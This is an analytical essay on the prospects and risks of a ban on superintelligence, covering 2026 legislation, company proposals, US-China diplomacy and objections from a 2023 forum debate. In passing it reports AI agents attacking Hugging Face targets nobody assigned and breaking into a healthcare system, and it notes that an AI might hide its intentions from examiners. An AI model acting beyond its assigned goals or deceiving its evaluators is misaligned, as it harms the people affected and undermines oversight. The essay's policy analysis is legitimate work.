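Many skeptics also underestimated China's willingness to talk. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments talked repeatedly in 2026. However, the more careful skeptics had doubted that China would agree to a binding limit on AI development. China has not done so, nor has the United States offered such a limit.

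The prediction about disasters has held up best. A commenter on the 2021 post thought governments would do nothing to meaningfully delay AI until there was a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks. The commenter thought the harm would have to be sudden and in one place, and that a slow worldwide rise in cancer rates would not prompt governments to act. No AI incident so far has caused sudden, concentrated harm on that scale, and no government has adopted a measure that would delay superintelligence by much.

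Smaller incidents have still had some influence. Sanders told the Senate that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's healthcare system, and that the British prime minister had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He introduced his bill two months after the Hugging Face attack. Although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, legislators can evidently respond to incidents that kill nobody.

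### Slowing down and prohibiting

Most of the prominent people who called for restraint in 2026 did not ask for a ban. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that using them to study the dangers of later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models are useful to study, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

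Amodei's September plan has three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei wants in American law.

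OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took a similar position on the same day. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would let companies pass each limit after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman presumably expect to pass the next limit, but a pessimist who thinks such safeguards are decades away might also accept this rule, since an honest regulator would stop everyone there.

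They also want shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. Companies face the same incentives as the countries in the table, and one that would never stop alone may still support a law that binds them all. This makes the industry a less reliable opponent of regulation than its profits would suggest. But as *TechRadar* notes in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, limits that rise over time are still far from a permanent prohibition.

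Sanders and Casar's bill contains such a prohibition. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that its pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such systems, or release those not already in use. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

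The broad definition of superintelligence may lose the bill support. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The usual definition requires more than matching human performance. Companies could plausibly argue that the bill covers products they already sell, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

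Sanders and Casar seem to recognize that a law in one country is not enough, because their bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere. A senator who fears that China would pull ahead if the United States stopped alone could still vote for a version of the bill that took effect only when China accepted the same rules.

The 2025 statement is closer to a call for a ban. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. People with such different politics rarely sign the same text. But signing required little of them, and they did not have to agree on inspections, penalties or who would go first.

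Opinion polls have the same weakness. In a 2023 YouGov survey of about 1,000 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent preferred to slow down AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The random error for a sample of this size is only about two percentage points.

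The wording matters more, because the 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superintelligence once somebody proved it safe. Even an optimist about alignment could be in the second group. The question also omits the drawbacks of a ban, such as foreign inspectors or slower progress against disease. Both organizations favor stricter controls on AI. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but other pollsters might have asked a question less favorable to their position.

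More recent polls suggest that many Americans are worried about AI. Giella reports a *Politico* poll in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders cited polling in which 81 percent said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI. Someone could give both answers and still prefer safety rules to a ban.

Votes are better evidence than polls because they have consequences, but so far Americans have voted on data centers, not on superintelligence. Sanders told the Senate that 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers had passed in November, but *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) puts the count at about 33 of roughly 45. Landes adds that voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their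 area, but many of them might accept one elsewhere.

Even so, campaigners for a ban may be able to use this opposition. Scher and colleagues note that a halt might attract people who fear unemployment or war more than misalignment. But a worker who joined the campaign to protect jobs might later accept a deal that protects jobs and lets the training runs continue.

### Who would fight a ban

A ban would eliminate most of the growth that investors in AI companies are paying for. Anthropic, which began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay, though Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Investors may tolerate a short delay that makes a company look responsible, but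 this is little evidence of how they would react to a permanent halt.

As more people own such shares through pension and index funds, more voters will lose money if a ban passes. The companies can also afford to lobby, and Sanders complained of hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying from large technology companies. Competitors keep releasing new models. The day after Amodei announced his delay, Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download and modify.

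The military argument may be harder to overcome than the commercial one, because it appeals to people who earn nothing from AI. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI would drive economic growth, innovation and military affairs, and that the Trump administration was right that America must win the AI race with China. An official who believes this will see a ban as choosing to lose that race.

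Anthropic has also argued for a large American lead. In an analysis of where the competition might stand in 2028, it recommended tighter controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories and faster adoption of AI in democracies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic cannot race to superintelligence without inducing others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that a leading company has more power to improve its rivals' safety practices. If both are right, Anthropic makes AI development faster and more careful, which a pessimist who thinks no company's care is nearly sufficient would count as a loss.

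The administration seems to agree with Feith. In late September, Trump said that the United States would not slow down. A few days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends some of the steps he had proposed, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies can drop those steps at any time. Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

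Skeptics consider these forces decisive. They expect the companies and the armed forces to fight every year to keep what they would lose, while most voters have more urgent worries than superintelligence. Somebody who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may still choose a candidate because of rent or healthcare. Congress has also struggled to pass even modest AI rules. According to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story published in *Fortune*, the Sanders bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress.

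Others think opinion could change quickly, and some events of 2026 support this view. Sanders and Bannon attended the same conference on AI in September. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill, and one of them called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. Governors who may run for president in 2028 rushed out plans to regulate AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants Democrats to make it a priority on the first day of the new Congress. Committee chairs can also summon company executives to testify under oath, which would give the public more evidence than essays and press releases do.

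Military opposition to a ban also depends largely on optimism about alignment, and might fade if that optimism did. Generals want weapons that obey orders, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went after targets nobody had given them. If officers expected a superintelligence to do the same, they would have little reason to want one, even to defeat China. Most of them probably expect engineers to fix the problem first. Investors' opposition depends on the same optimism, since they would not profit from a company whose product killed them.

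Lobbyists have a different advantage, because they can succeed without changing anyone's mind about the danger. They only need to weaken a strict bill, and legislators who want to seem responsible may be happy to help. Even if campaigners win a strong majority for action on AI, the industry may still decide what that action is. This seems a more serious threat to a ban than open opposition, because many moderate supporters would count the weaker law as a victory and stop pushing for more.

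### Washington and Beijing

The diplomacy of 2026 began with modest aims. In September, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to create a safety channel through which each country could urgently alert the other to AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing whether to build superintelligence.

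Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but said they would go on competing.

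Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same speech, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine *Veja*, Trump called the technology almost entirely positive but said that people must be very careful with its negative side, then promised not to allow any "globalist" regulation that would stifle it.

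Bessent announced the clearest result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. But it would not slow the development of superintelligence, because a government can keep humans involved in military decisions while its companies train more powerful models.

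Xi's words about human control sound closer to what campaigners want. If he believes that people could not control a superintelligence, the sentence implies that nobody should build one. But it could equally mean that China's government should control AI, or that American companies should be more careful. Because China is behind, its leaders also have a reason to ask the United States to slow down. Outside observers can't tell which meaning Xi intends, and presumably Trump can't either. Xi could make his meaning clearer by offering to admit inspectors to Chinese data centers if the United States did the same.

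American chip policy also gives China mixed signals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States maintains its export controls. In the model, such controls make the American lead safer, so they could reduce the pressure to race. But Chinese leaders may see them as evidence that the United States intends to win, and that a treaty limiting computing power would be another way to keep China behind.

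Better verification could reduce this distrust. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that technical tools for checking compliance would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Similar tools helped the nuclear powers do this. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to start preparing these measures. Engineers from the two countries could test an inspection method on a few data centers long before either government decided to limit anything. That would cost little and remove one excuse for refusing a ban later, when there may be less time to develop the tools.

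The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. Two leaders who meet four times in a year could reach an agreement faster than Congress could pass a law, but the agreement would depend heavily on the two of them. Senate approval of a treaty would make American commitments more durable, but would require the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

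### How the obstacles combine

We could estimate the chance of a ban by multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that American and Chinese leaders come to believe in the danger early enough, a 50 percent chance that each then prefers to stop as long as the other does, a 40 percent chance that they can then defeat opposition at home, and a 50 percent chance that they can then agree on inspections. The chance of a ban would then be 3 percent, which is above the 1.8 percent that a strong pessimist needed in the earlier example to justify a campaign.

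The chances of overcoming the last three obstacles depend on whether most leaders believe superintelligence would kill them. Leaders who believed this would fight harder against lobbyists and accept inspections they now consider outrageous. A skeptic who judged the obstacles by how they look now, when most leaders do not believe it, might put the chances at 15, 10 and 20 percent. With the same 30 percent for belief, the result is 0.09 percent, more than thirty times lower. To defend that figure, the skeptic would have to show that these obstacles would remain almost as large even if leaders came to believe superintelligence would kill them.

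Leaders might believe in the danger but disagree about how close it is, with each wanting to stop one step later than the others. Or they might come to believe in it only after their companies had built systems that could do most AI research, and by then the draft treaties would no longer be enough. Both problems get worse the longer leaders take to be convinced.

If only a disaster can convince governments, a ban depends on a survivable disaster that is large enough to frighten them. The 2021 commenter who expected governments to wait for something like September 11 therefore hoped that AI would be able to do obvious damage long before it could kill everyone. Nobody knows how much time there would be between the two. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, it might be only a few months, and governments have seldom negotiated a treaty that fast.

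## Whether a campaign for a ban could make things worse

If a campaign failed and had no other effects, it would waste only the time and money people spent on it. Someone with little hope for alignment could easily accept that loss. But a campaign might also do damage, such as slowing alignment research or helping to start a war, and the more damage it might do, the better its chance of success must be for it to be worth pursuing. A successful campaign could also do harm if governments enforced the ban brutally or let it collapse at a dangerous time.

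Participants in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum raised many of these objections. According to *Debate series*, the debate's announcement, that year's open letter for a pause seemed unlikely to succeed but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote one of the opening posts, *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thinks governments will probably never establish a worldwide halt and that it would be bad if they did, so showing that a halt is achievable would not be enough to answer her.

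### Alignment research without new models

Engineers usually make a system safe by watching it fail, correcting it and trying again. Belrose argues that a pause would interrupt this process, because researchers could test their ideas only on older models that developers already control fairly well. She points to the years before 2020, when nobody had anything like a general intelligence to study, and MIRI and others worked mostly on theory. She considers much of that theory useless or misleading. She expects that during a pause, false speculations would become orthodoxy again because no experiment could refute them.

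Commenters disagreed about how much the field needs new models. One thought a year of current progress was worth more than ten years of research before 2018. Another said their own alignment research did not involve language models and they could have done it in 2017. A third thought GPT-4 alone offered enough material for hundreds of doctoral theses. A much larger field might do more with old models than the few people who worked on alignment before 2020 did.

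Slower alignment research also matters less if AI stops becoming more capable in the meantime. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work at the present speed, and companies would otherwise build superintelligence in five. If a halt cut the speed of research in half, researchers would need 40 years, but they might have that long. But the halt would have to last 40 years instead of 20. If it had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting long enough would fall from 67 to 45 percent.

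The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Belrose was writing about a halt at the level of GPT-4, and even Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about later ones. A halt today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study. They still could not study failures that appear only in more powerful systems, but pessimists think nobody can safely study those failures by trial and error.

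### A faster jump when the halt ends

If a halt covered only the training of AI models, chips would keep improving. Belrose cites a historical trend in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of this accumulated potential, called an overhang, at once when the halt ended. The danger is that AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to find problems in one generation of models before the next arrives.

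Governments could lift a halt gradually. If they doubled the permitted training compute every year, developers would take four years to use up a sixteenfold overhang. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to such a schedule, and if a treaty collapsed, there would be no schedule to follow. Scher and colleagues' draft deals with part of the problem by restricting research on better AI chips. Belrose expects most pauses to leave hardware research unrestricted, since many ordinary products use the same hardware.

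A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* concluded instead that a pause should set a high limit on training compute. Suppose powerful AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train. A limit of 10^28 would still delay it, but would leave researchers with strong models and be harder to evade than a limit of 10^23. However, nobody knows in advance what level is dangerous. Another commenter suggested that a developer could train a hundred specialized models at 10^28 FLOP each and connect them, using 10^30 in total without breaking the limit.

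The overhang could be much larger under a plan to keep building hardware. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but keep adding computing power, partly because large models that reason in readable text may be easier to align than smaller, more opaque ones. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with firewood. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

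To deter cheating, each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy its rival's data centers after catching it cheating, because the government would expect to lose its own in return and would be no closer to winning the race. Forethought leans toward stopping hardware growth and improving software slowly, though it admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily.

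How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI already is. Forethought points out that a faster explosion adds little risk if the slower one was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, but could add a lot if the original risk was 10 percent. In the 2023 debate, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took the pessimistic view, arguing that if smarter-than-human AI is three years away, nobody will solve alignment in time whether progress is smooth or sudden, so even a few extra months to persuade governments are worth having.

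### When only the cautious obey

A partial ban could put AI development in worse hands. Belrose predicts that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a ban, or stay at home and secretly train models on foreign computers. Governments outside the ban would invest heavily to get ahead. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a 2025 forum essay on the plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a ban might change who wins the AI race by removing the companies now in the lead, so that an underground laboratory wins instead.

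How much a leaky ban adds to the risk of extinction depends on how much safer a careful developer would be than a careless one. Suppose the ban raises a careless developer's chance of building superintelligence first from 30 to 60 percent. If the risk of extinction is 30 percent when a careful developer builds it and 70 percent when a careless one does, the ban raises the overall risk from 42 to 54 percent. For a pessimist who puts these risks at 97 and 99 percent, the overall risk rises only from 97.6 to 98.2 percent. Bensinger holds roughly this view, and said that the future looked no better to him if the most responsible company built superintelligence first.

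In its post on countries that stay out of a ban, MIRI concedes that partial adoption slows the most responsible developers while reckless ones race ahead, which raises the odds of extinction or war. Companies in member countries would also lose business to less careful foreign ones and lobby their governments to leave. A member that discovered a rival close to superintelligence, and was not sure it could stop that rival, might abandon the agreement and race too.

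MIRI proposes to address this by making the coalition attractive as well as strict. The coalition's richer founders would pay for most of the early monitoring so that small countries could join cheaply later, and commitments would grow in stages as members learned to trust one another. This could work for a coalition led by the United States and China, which together could keep AI chips from almost everyone else. It would not help a country that stopped AI research alone, because its nearest rival would soon overtake it.

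A commenter familiar with MIRI's plans replied to the 2025 essay that a ban makes a secret project less likely to exist, because fewer people can get the chips, but that a badly designed ban might make such a project more likely to win. The commenter thought the outcome depends mostly on how hard superintelligence is to build. A ban can plausibly work if building it takes enormous resources, but if a small group can do it with modest resources, a ban favors people who break rules and hide their work.

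The essay's author replied that superintelligence is probably easy to build and that AI models are already becoming useful components of whatever comes next. If so, the objection is strong, and it gets stronger over time because each improvement in methods helps small groups. It is therefore a better argument against a late ban than against an early one.

### A race before the ban

Legislators debate a ban for months or years before it takes effect, and companies that see it coming may speed up their work. According to the 2025 essay, some will probably respond to a possible ban as they would to a competitor who might win. They might skip safety tests to finish a model while it is still legal.

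Expecting a prohibition can lead people to do more of what it is meant to prevent before it applies to them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners can lose the right to cut timber where red-cockaded woodpeckers live. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners whose land was closer to the birds were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, apparently to keep the woodpeckers from moving in.

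AI companies may have less room to accelerate than the landowners did, because they are already competing about as fast as their chips and staff allow. The commenter who answered the essay agreed that a looming ban would bring some recklessness forward, but thought it better for that to happen while the systems are weaker. Companies might also act more carefully in order to show legislators that a ban was unnecessary. Nobody has measured whether the added recklessness or the added caution would be larger. Campaigners could reduce the danger by asking for a temporary freeze on the largest training runs while governments negotiate, although that might set off a shorter race.

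### Enforcement and war

A ban that relies on force could start a war. Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. MIRI would try sanctions and sabotage first. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, warns that even sabotage risks a wider conflict when great powers use it against each other.

An attack can even strengthen the program it is meant to stop. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used Iraqi sources to reconstruct what followed, and concluded that Iraq had no real weapons program before the attack and that the attack caused it to begin a secret one. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Bombing a data center could similarly persuade a government to hide its AI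 program and spend much more on it.

Governments have also gone to war over programs that didn't exist. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely on the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Under a ban on superintelligence, intelligence services might be even more tempted to assume the worst, since they would expect a missed project to kill everyone. More inspections would reduce such mistakes, which is a reason for the superpowers to give up their vetoes over inspections on their own soil.

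Defenders of a ban can reply that an unrestrained race could also cause a war. A country about to fall permanently behind might attack before its rival built superintelligence. A ban should therefore be judged by how much it would change the existing risk of war. An agreement between the United States and China could lower that risk, while an attempt by one to impose a ban on the other would almost certainly raise it.

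### Government power

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might be hard to end. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. Governments might extend a temporary pause, or demand strict proof of safety, which he doubted anyone could supply for decades because an AI might hide its intentions from examiners. The growing overhang would also make officials more afraid to lift the pause.

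Maintaining such a pause would take more and more force. Barnett mentions an estimate of the human brain's computing power that implies about 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price keeps falling. Any country that left the agreement might become enormously rich. He observes that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though countries gain much less by becoming one. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, which might leave distrust and corruption behind.

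In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny if a worldwide halt worked, against a 1 to 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe from failed alignment. On those figures, a halt is clearly a bad idea. But someone who sees a 90 percent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone could accept her estimate of tyranny, consider tyranny as bad as extinction, and still prefer the halt.

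There are also good reasons to think her estimate is too high. David Manheim, who favors international regulation, replied that treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons have not produced a world government. Alexander called the worry about dictatorship silly. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or comply, and that voters would turn against this one once it interfered with their gaming computers. Another writer on the forum pointed out that American regulators didn't need a police state to make new nuclear reactors so expensive that construction almost stopped for decades.

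In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that adding one more ban to a long list would hardly change how powerful they are. They say a ban adopted today need not intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do, because cutting-edge AI needs huge numbers of specialized chips. They want to stop governments as well as companies from building superintelligence.

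This answer may not hold for long, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly admit. They say that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if governments let chips and algorithms keep improving. They want governments to prevent that, which means restricting research as well as chips. Officials would have to read more scientists' work than uranium controls ever required. If some research got past the restrictions, governments would have to choose between letting the ban fail and searching people's homes. Alexander may be right that voters would let the ban fail, but a dictatorship wouldn't need their consent. Even democracies have sometimes given up a lot of privacy when people were frightened enough.

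### The benefits a ban would delay

Aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases, so delaying it could mean many more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

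In the earlier example, a moderate hoped that a five-year ban would reduce the risk from 10 to 5 percent. That would save 400 million expected lives and lose at most 300 million to the delay, so the ban is only slightly better than going ahead. The strong pessimist hoped that a fifty-year ban would reduce the risk from 95 to 20 percent, which would save 6 billion expected lives and lose at most 3 billion at the present death rate. A small change in these estimates could reverse the moderate's decision but not the pessimist's. People who also care about future generations would usually accept longer delays, since extinction would prevent all future lives and a delay would only postpone the benefits of AI.

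A world without superintelligence has other dangers. Alexander gives AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but thinks that without it there is more than a 50 percent chance that humanity will be dead or in severe social decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. If that 50 percent were spread evenly over the century, the risk during a twenty-year ban would be about 13 percent, so on his numbers even a ban that removed all the danger from AI would bring only a modest gain. He adds that the decline would take generations and that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

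His figure for the dangers of doing without AI is much higher than some others. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century. More powerful AI also might not reduce that risk, since it could help people make diseases as well as cure them.

A ban would deprive patients of any medical discoveries that the forbidden larger models might have made possible. Some medical progress would continue, because Scher and colleagues' draft would still allow existing models and safe specialized systems.

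### Whether asking for a ban hurts milder rules

Some critics fear that demanding a ban makes every AI safety proposal look extreme. Legislators might then reject modest rules, such as safety tests before release, because they associate such rules with people who want to bomb data centers. If campaigners predict a catastrophe by a certain date and it doesn't happen, officials may stop listening to researchers with more cautious warnings.

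An extreme demand could instead make moderate ones look reasonable. Bensinger argued that people should say what they really want, in order of preference, including ideas that seem politically impossible. He reasoned that good ideas never get started if everybody waits for them to become popular before supporting them. A campaigner who follows this approach can ask for a ban and still tell legislators that safety tests are better than nothing.

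Sociologists call both possibilities radical flank effects. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested them in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. When the radicals used tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

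A study of a real protest found similar evidence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The increase was small, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else may have caused part of it.

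Radical tactics can still hurt the people who use them. In six experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that participants supported a movement less when its protesters behaved in extreme ways. If a campaign for a ban blocked roads or damaged laboratories, it might therefore help the moderates but lose support itself.

Most campaigners for a ban have radical aims but use ordinary tactics, such as books, bills and meetings with legislators. The 2022 experiments suggest that this combination does little to help moderates, and they show no sign that it hurts them. But the participants were members of the public answering questions about familiar causes, and the experiments measured support for organizations, not votes for laws. Legislators bargaining over AI might react differently.

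The demand for a ban may have helped in 2026, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits within about three months of the Sanders bill. But Amodei attributes his change of mind to the attack on Hugging Face and to AI's progress. The demand for a ban at least did not prevent milder proposals from spreading.

### What a thorough pessimist can discount

Someone who gives alignment no chance can ignore several of these harms. Slowing alignment research does no harm if the research was going to fail anyway. If the race kills everyone, it doesn't matter which company wins or how suddenly it ends. This person also wouldn't expect the delay to deprive them of cures that an aligned superintelligence might discover, because they think nobody will build one.

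Few pessimists are that certain, and if they have even small doubts, a campaign could still do harm by their own estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is nearly impossible, with a 1 percent chance of success, and a 20 percent chance that it is fairly easy, with a 90 percent chance of success. If a failed campaign disrupted research and lowered that 90 percent to 80, the overall chance of survival would fall by 2 percentage points. That loss could outweigh the expected benefit of a campaign with poor odds, even though this person thinks alignment is probably nearly impossible.

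Even the most thorough pessimist would lose time if companies raced to get ahead of a ban. If the campaign made them build superintelligence a year sooner and then failed, everyone would, on the pessimist's view, die a year earlier. A failed campaign might also discredit a better-organized one later on. Manheim thought there was a better case that weak treaties hinder stronger ones than that treaties simply backfire. That possibility should worry a pessimist who is counting on governments to eventually agree to a strict treaty.

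Enforcing a ban could start a war, which would be harmful whatever the prospects for alignment, though a pessimist about alignment may decide that the risk is worth taking. Suppose enforcement carries a 10 percent chance of a war that kills two billion people, and a ban would raise humanity's chance of survival from zero to 60 percent. In expectation, the war kills 200 million people and the ban saves about 4.8 billion. The case for a ban is much weaker if the ban is likely to collapse anyway, because humanity could suffer the war and still go extinct.

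Pessimism about alignment increases the danger of lasting repression. A moderate can ask for a short ban and hope that governments will give up their new powers when it ends. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible needs a permanent ban, and has to accept whatever enforcement it requires as computers get cheaper and methods improve. They have the most to gain from a ban, but also the most reason to care who would control the inspectors in fifty years.
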